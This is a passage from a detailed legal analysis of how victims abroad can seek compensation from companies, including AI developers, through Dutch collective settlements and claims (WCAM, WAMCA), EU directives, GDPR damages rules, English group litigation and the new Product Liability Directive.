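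Van Lith had already called the court's use of the European rules "ill-founded", because the people a settlement is meant to benefit are not defendants in the ordinary sense. She suggested that parties include a clause in the settlement choosing the Amsterdam court. No investor challenged the court's jurisdiction over the Converium settlement, so nobody tested the argument at the final hearing. Clifford Chance's *The Converium decision* (2012) concluded that a company could give the court jurisdiction simply by having a Dutch foundation or association sign the settlement for the victims.

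Some investors objected that the Americans had received relatively more. When the court declared the settlement binding on 17 January 2012, it ruled that the difference was reasonable because the foreign investors were in a weaker legal position. The New York court had excluded them, and they had not sued anywhere else. Mondaq (2012), an article by Converium's lawyers, adds that the court took account of *Morrison*, even though the Supreme Court decided it after the companies had announced the settlement. Without the Dutch deal, foreign investors had no effective way to enforce their claims, either alone or together.

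This is a convincing estimate of what the investors could have won. It also means that people without a good court to sue in may have to accept less for the same loss. Shell's foreign investors avoided this because the clause matched their terms to the American ones. If an American settlement over deepfakes left out a woman in Poland, the company could offer her much less than an American would get for a similar image, and *Converium* suggests that the Amsterdam court might approve it.

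### Fortis: why the court refused a deal worth €1.2 billion

The court does not approve every difference in payment. In June 2017 it refused a settlement for shareholders of Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer that broke up in 2008 after joining the takeover of the bank ABN Amro. Dutch courts had already found that Fortis mismanaged its finances and misled investors, including about its exposure to risky American mortgages. In 2016 its successor, Ageas, agreed with four organisations to pay shareholders up to €1.204 billion.

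The deal described in the ruling, Gerechtshof te Amsterdam (2017), classed shareholders as active if they had joined the negotiating organisations by the end of 2014 and as inactive otherwise. It set aside two-thirds of the money for active shareholders, who held about a quarter of the shares. Someone who bought 1,000 shares in early June 2008 would have received €1,280 as an active shareholder and about €850 as an inactive one.

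Inactive shareholders could not count on the €850, because their fund was large enough only if no more than about 25 percent of them applied. Ageas's economic advisers knew of no European figures for claims rates, but thought a rate that low was plausible because rates in American shareholder settlements averaged between 20 and 35 percent.

Ageas and the organisations said the inactive shareholders were free riders who benefited from other people's lawsuits without sharing the cost. The court rejected this argument because Dutch law is meant to let people wait for a collective result instead of suing one by one. It also feared that organisations would rush to sue or join the negotiations if doing so could get their members more money. Active shareholders could receive extra money for costs they had incurred, but not more compensation for the same loss.

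The organisations' fees made the court more suspicious. VEB was to receive €25 million, although it put its costs at about €6 million, and the four organisations would have received €45 million in total. This money was in addition to the shareholders' compensation, but it gave the organisations a reason to want the deal approved even if it was poor for non-members.

The court also found the release too broad. It covered events at Fortis in 2007 and 2008 "including but not limited to" those the agreement described. Other shareholders were suing over the break-up of the bank, and the deal would have ended their claims unless they opted out. The court held that Ageas could ask for a release only for the events the agreement named.

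The parties told the court that this was the best deal they could reach. The court gave them four months to revise it and suggested changing the division of the money, the release and the organisations' fees. In December 2017 they signed a revised agreement that took account of the court's main concerns, according to Ageas' *Court decision Fortis settlement scheduled for 13 July 2018* (2018). The total rose by about €100 million to €1.3 billion. The court declared the new deal binding on 13 July 2018, as Proskauer's *Dutch court approves collective settlement of Fortis shareholders claims* (2018) reports. The parties had first requested an opt-out period of three months, but shareholders had five, according to Ageas' *Practical details about the Fortis settlement* (2018).

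The first refusal in *Fortis* is reassuring for people abroad, who seldom take part in the negotiations. The judges looked closely at how the settlement treated shareholders who had not taken part. A Canadian court applying *Currie*, which requires adequate representation, would probably give weight to such a review.

### Does the declaration bind people in other countries?

If Ana does nothing, the declaration ends her claim in the Netherlands. It ends her claim at home only if the courts there recognize it. If country B is in the EU, its courts must generally accept Dutch judgments, but Van Lith found it uncertain whether a WCAM declaration counts as a judgment or as a court settlement. The difference matters because European law provides for enforcing court settlements, but doesn't clearly let a company use one to block a new lawsuit. Van Lith recommended treating the declaration as a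 judgment. The Fortis case supports her view, since the court there did much more than record what the parties had agreed.

Zurich's lawyers in *Converium* also thought that courts in the EU, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland would in principle have to recognise the declaration, though they noted that there was no case law on the question (Mondaq, *Converium*, 2012). The UK, home to many of the investors, has since left the EU's system.

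Even if the declaration counts as a judgment, Ana could object that she did not receive proper notice. The European rule on late notice protects only defendants, but the Amsterdam court treats the people covered by a WCAM settlement as defendants to claim jurisdiction over them. A company that relies on this reasoning can't easily deny them a defendant's right to proper notice.

Notifying victims properly is difficult when they live all over the world. In the Shell case, bailiffs sent about 112,000 notices to known investors abroad, using the method and language required for each country. Shell had supplied the list of names, and the bailiffs told Van Lith that it was rather out of date. More than 400,000 other people were unknown or had no usable address. For them, the notice appeared on a website and in more than 47 newspapers in 22 countries. The court did not require advertisements in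 countries with fewer than 50 known investors.

In the Netherlands, the settlement would bind an investor in one of those countries even if she had never heard of it. According to Van Lith, the company takes the risk that a court abroad will let such an investor sue. Van Lith considered this risk small because few people were likely to be dissatisfied with the compensation.

Like the Canadian courts, a court in country B would probably look at how the company designed the notice rather than at whether Ana saw it. She would have a much stronger case if the company had not advertised there at all.

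Some critics object in principle to the Dutch court's reach. The blog Conflict of Laws quotes a report that accused the Netherlands and the UK of "manoeuvring themselves" into position to attract collective claims, citing *Converium* as an example. The blog also raises the opposite view, that the Dutch rules are an attempt to give more people access to justice.

### What an AI settlement would need

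Companies seldom use the WCAM. *An overview of the Netherlands*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, counts nine settlements declared binding from July 2005 to 2024. Six came before February 2012 and *Fortis* was at least the seventh, so at most two followed it. Among the first six and *Fortis*, only the DES settlement concerned physical injury. The others compensated investors or customers of financial companies.

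Above all, an AI settlement would need a company willing to pay to end litigation. Shell had a reason to settle because it faced a class action in the United States. Ageas faced lawsuits in two countries after Dutch courts had ruled against Fortis, and its lawyer told the judges that the shareholders' organisations had made life miserable for the company. Clearview has no such reason to settle with Europeans because it has no assets in the EU. The companies behind Grok may become more willing to settle if claims for damages like the one Jess Asato has brought in London succeed and become more common.

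Anthropic's American settlement left out a group much like Converium's foreign investors, including the Kenyan novelist whose book appeared only in Nairobi. Anthropic could agree with a Dutch foundation to pay these authors, say, $100 per book. *Converium* suggests that the court might accept a sum far below the American one because these authors have weaker claims. But their weaker claims also give Anthropic little reason to offer them anything.

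The foundation would also need support in the countries where most of the victims live. Shareholder associations and institutional investors from Switzerland and the UK backed the foundation in the Converium case. Each organisation that signs needs to represent only a sufficiently large part of the group, so Offlimits could represent Dutch victims of Grok while partner organisations represented victims in Brazil or India.

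The parties would then have to agree on how much compensation to pay. The agreement has to group victims by the nature and seriousness of their loss. For shares, the parties could calculate the loss from the dates of purchase and sale. For sexual deepfakes, they might agree on $500 for an image that nobody shared and $5,000 for one that spread widely.

Differences between national laws may also make separate groups necessary. A 2007 settlement with the bank Dexia over risky investment products covered only people who had bought them in the Netherlands. Belgian consumer law would probably have given Belgian residents much more, so Dexia made a separate agreement with them. An AI company might need a separate deal for residents of Illinois, who have unusually strong claims over the use of their faces.

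The late opt-out could protect the rejected job applicant, but it also makes a settlement less final for the company, because new claims may appear long after it has paid. The company might therefore offer less money, or refuse to settle until an investigation has shown who was affected.

The release would also need clear limits. Under the *Fortis* ruling, a company that settled over sexualised images could not obtain a release for events the agreement did not name, such as training its model on the same people's private photos. To be released from liability for both, it would have to describe both in the agreement and offer reasonable compensation.

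Finally, a low claims rate can make a settlement very cheap for the company. If the budgeting app company promises $20 to each of its million subscribers and 25 percent apply, it pays $5 million, but the release also binds the other 750,000, except those who opt out. The company could instead refund the cards its subscribers used to pay, without waiting for them to apply. The court has a legal basis for encouraging this, since it must consider under article 7:907(3) how easily people can get their money.

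## Dutch and European collective claims against a company that will not settle

The WCAM works only if the company agrees to pay. Before 2020, a Dutch foundation could take an unwilling company to court on behalf of a group, but it could ask only for an order or for a ruling that the company had acted unlawfully. Victims then had to negotiate or sue for compensation. Since 1 January 2020, a second law, the WAMCA, has let a foundation or association claim damages for the whole group. If the company refuses to settle, the court can decide what the company must pay.

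Organisations had started 112 WAMCA cases by mid-April 2026, 42 of them for damages, according to Legal 500's *Netherlands* (2026), a guide by the Dutch law firm Lindenbaum. Nobody knows yet how well WAMCA works for victims. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), the official evaluation of the law, found no final award of collective damages by the end of April 2025.

### How a WAMCA case proceeds

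An organisation that wants damages must first show that it will protect the victims' interests. It needs a supervisory board, relevant experience, a way for victims to take part in decisions and enough money to finish the case. Its founding directors must not seek to profit through it. An outside investor may pay for the case, but the organisation must keep control of it, including any decision to settle. Offlimits avoided most of these tests in the Grok case by not asking for damages.

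The case also needs a close enough connection with the Netherlands. *Unlocking the WAMCA*, a guide by Horeman, de Monchy and colleagues at the Dutch law firm De Brauw, lists three ways to meet this test: most of the victims live in the Netherlands, the events took place there, or the company is based there and other circumstances also tie the case to the country. A Dutch subsidiary alone is therefore not enough. If a Californian company's chatbot harmed a million people in India and a thousand in the Netherlands, a foundation would struggle to bring all their claims in Amsterdam.

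Before suing, the organisation must invite the company to talks and give it two weeks to respond. After suing, it has two days to enter the case in a public register. Other organisations then have three months, or up to six with the court's permission, to bring their own claims over the same events. The court combines these claims and checks that they are similar enough, that the group is large enough and that the case is not obviously hopeless. It then chooses a lead organisation (the "exclusive representative") by comparing the candidates' experience and the size of the groups and losses they represent.

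Next, the court defines the group. Dutch residents are included unless they opt out, and they have at least a month to do so. People abroad are normally included only if they opt in by writing to the court. A party can ask the court to include people abroad unless they opt out, and Dutch courts have granted some of these requests and refused others. Courts can no longer grant such requests in consumer cases that fall under an EU directive and began on or after 25 June 2023.

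Suppose the budgeting app company is based in Amsterdam and overcharged 100,000 subscribers in the Netherlands and 60,000 elsewhere by $40 each. If nobody opts out, the Dutch subscribers' claims are worth $4 million. If 5 percent of the foreign subscribers opt in, they add only $120,000 of the $2.4 million that foreign subscribers were overcharged. Ana, who lives abroad and never heard of the case, gets nothing from it, but she keeps her claim, which she would have lost under a WCAM settlement.

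The court then usually pauses the case for settlement talks. A settlement that binds the group must meet the same standards as one under the WCAM, and group members, including those abroad who opted in, get another chance to opt out. If the parties do not settle, the court decides whether the company is liable. If it is, the court sets up a compensation scheme, often after asking both sides for proposals.

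Where possible, the scheme sorts victims into categories so that the court does not have to calculate each person's loss. In a case about hiring software, for example, applicants rejected for a specific job might receive more than those whose applications were only delayed. Dutch courts do not award punitive damages, so the payments can only compensate for harm.

### Apple: one court for the whole Dutch market

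A foundation also has to find a court with jurisdiction over the company. Many technology companies run their European business from Ireland, and under EU rules the normal place to sue a company is its home country. A claimant can also sue where the harmful event took place or where the damage occurred. This rule identifies a particular local court as well as a country, so when millions of people have bought something online, their claims may belong in many different courts.

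Two Dutch foundations sued Apple on behalf of people and businesses that bought apps in the Dutch version of its App Store. Apple keeps a commission of 15 or 30 percent on apps that other developers sell there. The foundations argue that this commission is excessive, that Apple is abusing its dominant position and that users have suffered damage. Apple replied that the Dutch courts had no jurisdiction because nothing harmful had happened in the Netherlands, and that at most the Amsterdam court could hear claims about purchases made in Amsterdam.

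The Amsterdam court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance in 2023. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the damage occurred where each user lived. As BarentsKrans' *Important opinion on Article 7(2) jurisdiction in mass litigation* explains, a foundation would then have had to start a case in each of the eleven Dutch districts, although the courts could have transferred those cases to a single district.

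On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that approach in case C-34/24. Its press release, *The Netherlands courts have jurisdiction to hear a representative action* (2025), describes the Dutch App Store as a "virtual space" that corresponds to the whole country. The store is in Dutch, some of its apps are made for the Dutch market, and Apple directs people to it if their account is registered in the Netherlands. A purchase there can therefore cause damage in the Netherlands even if the buyer was abroad at the time.

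The Court also took into account that, under the WAMCA, a foundation sues in its own right for people it cannot yet name, so judges can't be expected to locate each person's damage before the case begins. Any Dutch court that can hear this kind of case may hear it for all users of the Dutch store. This spares the courts from examining the same economic evidence eleven times and perhaps reaching different conclusions. Apple could also have foreseen a Dutch lawsuit about a store it had designed for Dutch customers.

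The ruling brings together claimants within one country, but not across Europe. A Belgian who bought the same app in the Belgian store would have to rely on a case in Belgium or in Apple's home country.

### AI services without a Dutch store

Many AI companies offer the same website to everyone. A chatbot subscription with Dutch advertising, Dutch payment methods and accounts registered by country would look fairly similar to Apple's store, but a model that anyone can download from a single worldwide page would not, even if thousands of Dutch people used it.

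Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Houthoff's *Dutch WAMCA Class Action* (2026) argues that it is focused on competition law and hard to apply to other collective claims. *Online platforms and the Brussel I bis Regulation*, by Hausfeld, which acts for a claimant in the case, finds strong arguments for a broader reading, but only for other anticompetitive conduct in digital markets. A foundation suing over a chatbot's bad medical advice could cite the ruling, but a court might not apply it.

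The ruling is even less help to people who never used the product, because they bought nothing in any store. A case against TikTok gives them a better argument. The Amsterdam District Court treated the damage from violations of personality rights, which protect interests such as privacy and reputation, as occurring where the victim has her "centre of interests", usually where she lives and works. A woman in Utrecht whose face appears in a sexual deepfake could use this rule even if she had never opened Grok.

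But every victim has her own centre of interests, so TikTok argued that the Amsterdam court could hear only the claims of people in its district. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in October 2025 because splitting up the case would cause unreasonable delay. Houthoff's *Collective action against TikTok* (2025) calls it striking that the court used Dutch procedural law to limit a European rule while the Apple case was still pending. Two months after the TikTok ruling, the Court of Justice allowed a single court to hear the Apple case, so the TikTok ruling now looks more likely to stand. A company accused over deepfakes could still argue that the Apple ruling depended on facts specific to the App Store.

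These European rules apply to companies based in the EU. Under Dutch law, the Amsterdam court accepted jurisdiction over TikTok's companies outside the EU because the claims against them were connected with those against TikTok Ireland. A foundation could try the same argument against an American AI developer that has an Irish subsidiary. The argument would not work against Clearview, which has no EU company.

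### TikTok and Amazon: data claims on hold

Three foundations sued TikTok in 2021 over its use of personal data. One, SOMI, claimed €1.4 billion, according to NL Times' *SOMI*. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that a second, Take Back Your Privacy, was seeking €2 billion with the Dutch consumers' association over children's data. The third also represents adults, who made up 70 percent of TikTok's Dutch users. Pinsent Masons (2023) reported that more than 1.5 million children were affected. If the €2 billion were divided among all of them, each would receive about €1,300.

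The Amsterdam court accepted jurisdiction in November 2022. It later chose one lead organisation for children and another for adults, but would not let them claim for distress or other non-financial harm. According to Conflict of Laws' *International tech litigation reaches the next level*, the court thought such claims would require it to assess every victim separately, which it considered impossible in a collective case. The same reasoning would have prevented most deepfake victims from obtaining collective damages.

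The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 7 October 2025. It reasoned that all the users' claims rest on the same facts and alleged violations, and that a court can handle differences between users by grouping them into categories. A foundation could therefore claim for the distress of a large group of deepfake victims.

However, the Court of Appeal put the data protection part of the case on hold until the Court of Justice answered questions from a case against Amazon. More than four years after the first claims, the courts had still not decided whether TikTok had broken the law. Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland, the foundation suing Amazon, had met the company in September 2023 without reaching a deal, and its summons set a first court date of 31 January 2024. The Rotterdam court sent the questions to the Court of Justice in August 2025.

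The main question in *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) is whether a foundation can claim damages under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for people who have not asked it to. The regulation refers to a "mandate" from the people concerned, but the Dutch collective action law (WAMCA) includes Dutch residents in a case unless they opt out. The Rotterdam court also asked whether it matters that people can opt out twice, once after a lead organisation is chosen and again after a settlement.

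If the Court of Justice requires a mandate, foundations will have to sign people up before claiming GDPR damages for them. A case for 1.5 million children might shrink to the few whose parents signed them up. People abroad would lose less, because they usually have to opt in anyway, but with fewer Dutch claimants the case could become too small to finance. The ruling would not affect claims under other laws, such as consumer law.

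In October 2025 a Dutch court also paused mass privacy claims against Meta until the European rulings arrive. Foundations have kept suing, and in June 2026 SOMI began a claim against Snapchat over what it calls addictive design.

### Uber: an algorithm and drivers in seven countries

A claim over Uber's automated pay system is a closer match for victims abroad. The foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed it at the Amsterdam District Court (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 3 September 2026). It concerns about 241,000 drivers and could reach billions of euros, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

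The drivers work in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. They can try to sue together in Amsterdam because Uber B.V., the company that the foundation holds responsible for their data, is established in the Netherlands. The foundation therefore doesn't need to rely on the reasoning in the Apple ruling. It still has to show that the case is closely enough connected with the Netherlands, but the allegation that a Dutch company misused the data should help.

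Uber used to pay drivers fixed rates for time and distance. The foundation alleges that an algorithm now sets the pay for each trip using undisclosed factors, and that this breaks the GDPR's limits on important decisions made without human involvement. Drivers say Uber has offered different people different pay for the same job. Uber rejects the claim and says it does not adjust offers based on a driver's behaviour or history of accepting trips.

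TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that the consultancy Oxera, working for the foundation, estimated that affected drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year in the UK since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022. In independent research, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers and also found that pay fell and Uber's share rose after the change to dynamic pay. But they worked with drivers and union organisers, and 258 drivers may not be typical of the whole workforce. Neither study covers Poland or Romania, where the foundation will need other evidence.

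Drivers outside the Netherlands will normally have to opt in by written notice to the court, which they can give only after the judges have chosen a lead organisation. Signing up with the foundation now does not replace that notice. *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), a letter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), estimates that the system affects up to 100,000 drivers in the UK. If each had lost £5,300 a year for five years, their claims would total £2.65 billion, or £265 million if only 10,000 opted in.

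The foundation could ask the court to include foreign drivers on an opt-out basis. The ban on doing so covers consumer cases, so it probably does not apply to drivers, who use the app to earn a living. Uber might then argue that British or Polish courts would not accept the result as binding, as Vivendi did about French investors.

Two drivers who worked in Portugal and the UK have already won a case against Uber in Amsterdam after it dismissed them by algorithm. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to obey an order to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties did not measure the drivers' lost earnings.

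Regulators have imposed much larger sums as fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without adequate notice, and Uber said it would appeal. *Fair Pay for All*, a campaign page by the British drivers' union ADCU, says drivers received nothing after an earlier fine of €290 million.

The foundation sent Uber its formal demand in November 2025. Legal 500 expects a WAMCA case to take three to four years to reach a decision on the merits, excluding any interim appeal, so the drivers may wait until 2029 or 2030. Their claim, like the Amazon case, relies on the GDPR, so they may wait longer if the Amazon ruling goes against foundations.

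### The EU Representative Actions Directive

Consumers elsewhere in Europe have an alternative to a Dutch foundation. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every EU country to let approved organisations, called qualified entities, sue companies on behalf of consumers. These organisations can seek an order to stop the unlawful practice or redress such as compensation or a refund. Each country chooses its own procedure, so one may include residents in a case unless they opt out, while another may require them to opt in.

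A qualified entity approved in one country for cross-border cases can sue in the others. For example, a Polish consumer organisation could sue in Amsterdam. The Dutch court could not re-examine whether the organisation deserved its approved status, but it could check whether the particular case was suitable. The organisation could also sue an AI company's European subsidiary in Ireland, which would avoid the argument about where an online purchase causes damage.

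Consumers who live outside the country where the case takes place must opt in. Under the Dutch version of the rule, they must also declare that nobody is pursuing the same claim for them elsewhere in the EU or the European Economic Area. This prevents double payment and makes it harder for people to argue later that the result doesn't bind them.

The directive applies only to breaches of the EU laws on its list, which includes the GDPR. Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, added the act to that list. If a company used a banned manipulative system on customers in several countries, a qualified entity could ask a court to stop it. Compensation is harder to get because the AI Act does not itself give individuals a right to damages. The qualified entity would have to show that the breach also entitled the victims to money under another law, such as national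 liability rules. The act's duties take effect in stages, so the claim could rely only on those that already applied when the company acted.

The directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. It does not require that person to have bought anything, so a qualified entity could argue that people depicted in deepfakes are covered, although a company would probably dispute this. Uber drivers would have a much weaker argument. The directive gives a Brazilian consumer group no right to sue, so Brazilian victims would need a European organisation willing to include them.

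### Who profits and how long victims wait

Investors pay for nearly all WAMCA damages cases. Legal 500 found only three of the 42 cases without such funding. Horeman and colleagues, whose firm defends companies in these cases, estimate that a long case easily costs the claimant millions, so an organisation that relies on donations can rarely afford one.

Critics worry that the investors who fund these claims will benefit more than the victims. An investor may push for a quick settlement when the victims would do better to continue, or prolong a case that the victims would rather settle. The *Fortis* settlement, in which one shareholder organisation was to receive about four times its costs, gives the worry about self-interest some basis. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also warns that mass litigation could lower the value of innovative Dutch companies and hurt citizens who own shares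 in them.

Dutch judges have started to limit what investors can earn from funding collective claims. One court accepted fees of 10 to 25 percent of the compensation as generally reasonable and required a specific justification for anything higher. In the TikTok case, the Amsterdam District Court said it would cap the fee at five times the investment and allow it to come only from money that victims collect. Unclaimed money would go back to the company.

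Suppose a court awards €40 each to 500,000 app users and 200,000 of them apply. The company pays €8 million instead of €20 million. With a 25 percent fee, the investor gets €2 million and each applicant gets €30. An investor who had spent €3 million would lose money. Because the fee depends on how many people apply, investors have a good reason to help victims apply, but they are unlikely to finance a case about small losses unless the group is very large.

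The case for allowing investors to fund these claims is that most would otherwise never reach a court. A company that wrongly takes €40 from each of 500,000 people keeps €20 million if nobody sues. If an investor funds the claim and each person receives €30 after the investor's fee, they are still better off than if they had received nothing. *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* (den Hollander, 2025) makes the related point that harm from the misuse of data is often spread across many people and still needs a proper remedy.

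The slow pace of these cases is harder to defend. By April 2025, five years after the law took effect, only ten cases that could lead to damages had passed the entry tests. Rijnhout and colleagues found that the long first phase also gives the company less reason to settle. An AI company can replace the disputed product several times before a court decides whether it was lawful, and by then victims may have moved or lost their records.

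The evaluators suggest certifying organisations that sue regularly, so that courts need not examine them in every case. They also suggest letting judges skip settlement talks that come too early. They found no sign that the WAMCA was attracting foreign parties to the Netherlands, so there seems little reason to make it harder for people abroad to join collective claims.

Some claimants now avoid the WAMCA. They transfer their claims to a single organisation or authorise it to sue for them, and it brings the claims together in an ordinary lawsuit. People abroad can take part if their own country's law allows the transfer. Legal 500 reports that these cases usually move faster, but they are practical only when each person has lost enough to make signing up worthwhile. This route could suit a driver who has lost £5,300 a year, but probably not a subscriber who has lost $40.

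## Suing at home with a foreign finding as proof

A victim with no collective claim to join can still sue in her own country. If an authority abroad has penalised the company, she may not have to prove from scratch that it broke the law. How much the penalty proves depends on who imposed it, under which law, and where she sues. She also has to prove how the company's conduct harmed her, which the authority probably never examined.

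### How much weight a foreign finding has

EU competition law gives claimants the most help. Suppose Italy's competition authority decides that an AI company abused its market power to overcharge subscribers, and the company's appeals fail. In an Italian damages case, the company can no longer deny the infringement. A claimant in Spain can present the same decision as at least prima facie evidence, so the company has to produce evidence to rebut it. But the Italian authority probably looked only at the Italian market, so the Spanish claimant must also show that the company did the same thing in Spain.

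Other areas of law have weaker rules or none:

| Who made the finding | Effect in a damages case in an EU country |
|---|---|
| Competition authority of the same country | The court must accept a final decision |
| European Commission, in a competition case | The court can't contradict the decision |
| Competition authority of another EU country | At least prima facie evidence |
| Any EU court or authority, on an infringement that harmed consumers collectively | Usable as evidence in later redress claims; national law determines its weight |
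| EU data protection authority | No EU rule sets its weight |
| Authority outside the EU | Usually no set weight |

The Representative Actions Directive's rule on using foreign findings as evidence in consumer cases covers only final decisions about the same company and practice. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a complaint to a regulator and a lawsuit can proceed independently of each other. A French judge may find the Dutch decision against Clearview persuasive, but EU law does not require her to follow it.

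English law is stricter about using another court's findings as proof. In *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), the Court of Appeal refused to let a claimant use a driver's conviction for careless driving as evidence in a civil case over the same crash. Parliament later made an exception for convictions by British courts, but not for foreign ones. Jess Asato therefore can't prove her London claim over Grok by citing the Dutch judge's conclusions. She could still use the evidence behind them, such as the video that Offlimits had Grok make.

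### Settlements without admission

Many penalties come from settlements in which the company admits nothing, such as Shell's with the SEC and Meta's in Australia. A claimant can show the court what the authority alleged, but the company will reply that it paid to avoid the cost of a trial.

A settlement without a finding of infringement can still have some value as evidence. The European Commission sometimes closes a competition case by accepting a company's promises instead of finding an infringement. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice held that national courts must treat the Commission's preliminary assessment in such a case as an indication of an infringement, and possibly as prima facie evidence. No similar rule covers a settlement with the FTC.

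The authority's documents would often be more useful than its conclusions, but a private claimant usually can't see them.

### Getting documents from an American company

An American statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to hand over documents or give testimony for use in a foreign court case. Anyone with an interest in that case can apply, and can do so before it begins if they have a real prospect of bringing it. A victim seeking documents held by OpenAI or Anthropic would apply to the federal court in San Francisco.

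The judge does not have to agree. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court listed four things to consider:

- whether the company is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign court could then order disclosure itself
- whether the foreign court would welcome American help
- whether the applicant is trying to get around the foreign country's limits on gathering evidence
- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome

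The chip maker AMD wanted documents to support its complaint to the European Commission about Intel. It won in the Supreme Court, but the trial judge then refused the request, partly because the Commission had said it did not want the documents.

A victim can ask the company for the documents in the FTC's file, but she can't use the statute to get them from the FTC itself, because a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2000 that the statute does not apply to the federal government. She will need an American lawyer, and the company can make the application expensive by opposing it, so the procedure suits a foundation suing for thousands of people better than someone with a €500 claim.

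### Damage and causation under the GDPR

For someone whose data an AI company misused, the most likely basis for a claim in the EU is Article 82 of the GDPR. Pinsent Masons sets out three conditions: the company infringed the regulation, the person suffered damage, and the infringement caused it. A regulator's decision helps to prove only the infringement.

The damage need not be financial. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), an Austrian man claimed €1,000 because he felt upset and exposed after the postal service used an algorithm to predict which political party he was likely to favour. The Court of Justice held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that countries may not reject a claim because the distress was too slight.

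Later rulings explain what counts as distress. In one case, a bank accidentally sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else in his industry. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the court ruled in 2025 that worry and anger can count as damage if the applicant proves he felt them. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter and then asked what data it held on him. The optician refused because it considered the request abusive. According to SCC Online (2026), the court held that losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company has used it, can count as damage if the claimant actually suffered it and his own conduct was not its main cause.

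Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) describes a case in which criminals published the data of a music streaming service's users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in November 2025 that loss of control over personal data is damage in itself. But Freshfields (2026) reports that a German higher regional court rejected a claim over unwanted marketing in March 2026 and held that a person has not lost control of data that was already public. Clearview could use that argument, since it copied photos from public websites. A claimant could answer that the measurements Clearview took of her face had never been public.

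The sums are small. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had copied from Facebook, the German federal court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control alone. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), an EU court applying parallel rules for EU institutions awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his data to the United States. That case was under appeal when Mondaq published a review of the year's rulings.

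A large fine does not increase these sums. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the criteria for setting fines play no part in calculating compensation, which is meant to make up for the damage, not to punish. The Greek regulator fined Clearview €20 million, but that would not give a Greek woman suing the company a stronger claim to €5,000.

The EU is considering GDPR changes that could narrow some claims against AI developers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed a position that would let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Many developers already train on this basis, but its legality is disputed. The existing rules still apply because the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

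### Group claims in England since *Lloyd v Google*

Individual awards of a few hundred euros rarely cover the cost of a lawsuit, so claimants need to sue together. In England, the Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about conduct an American regulator had already penalised.

In 2011 and 2012 Google allegedly got around the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser to track people for advertising. It paid the FTC a $22.5 million penalty in 2012 without admitting liability, and none of that went to British users. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, then sued in London for about 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales. He asked for the same amount for each of them, regardless of their individual circumstances. He suggested £750 each, which would have come to about £3 billion.

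The Supreme Court ruled that the data protection law of the time compensated people only for financial loss or distress, not for loss of control over their data alone. Each user would have had to show what Google did with their data and how it affected them. The judges said Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which users could claim individually. But such a ruling brings in no money to pay an investor, and few people would then sue over a small sum.

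*Lloyd* concerned a law that Parliament replaced in 2018, so lawyers can argue that the present law is more generous. They have had little success with other types of claim. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to DeepMind for a medical app. The ICO had found in 2017 that the trust broke data protection law. Prismall instead claimed misuse of private information, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances varied too much.

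Deepfake victims in England can still sue individually or join a case in which each claimant is named. They may have suffered enough to make suing worthwhile, whereas someone whose browsing Google tracked almost certainly has not.

### The new Product Liability Directive

People physically injured by an AI system will soon have a stronger claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it defines software as a product. Its recitals (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) add that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet.

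The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers older ones, but an update that substantially changes an old AI system may bring it under the new rules. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

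- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory EU or national safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the case is still too technically difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

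Suppose an AI system that sets insulin doses puts a diabetic woman in a Lisbon hospital, and American authorities have already recalled the system. A Portuguese court can take a competent authority's recall into account, but according to the recitals, a recall does not create a presumption of defect. A breach of American safety rules would not create one either, because the presumption requires a breach of EU or national law. The recall would help her much more if the documents behind it showed that the system also broke a European rule.

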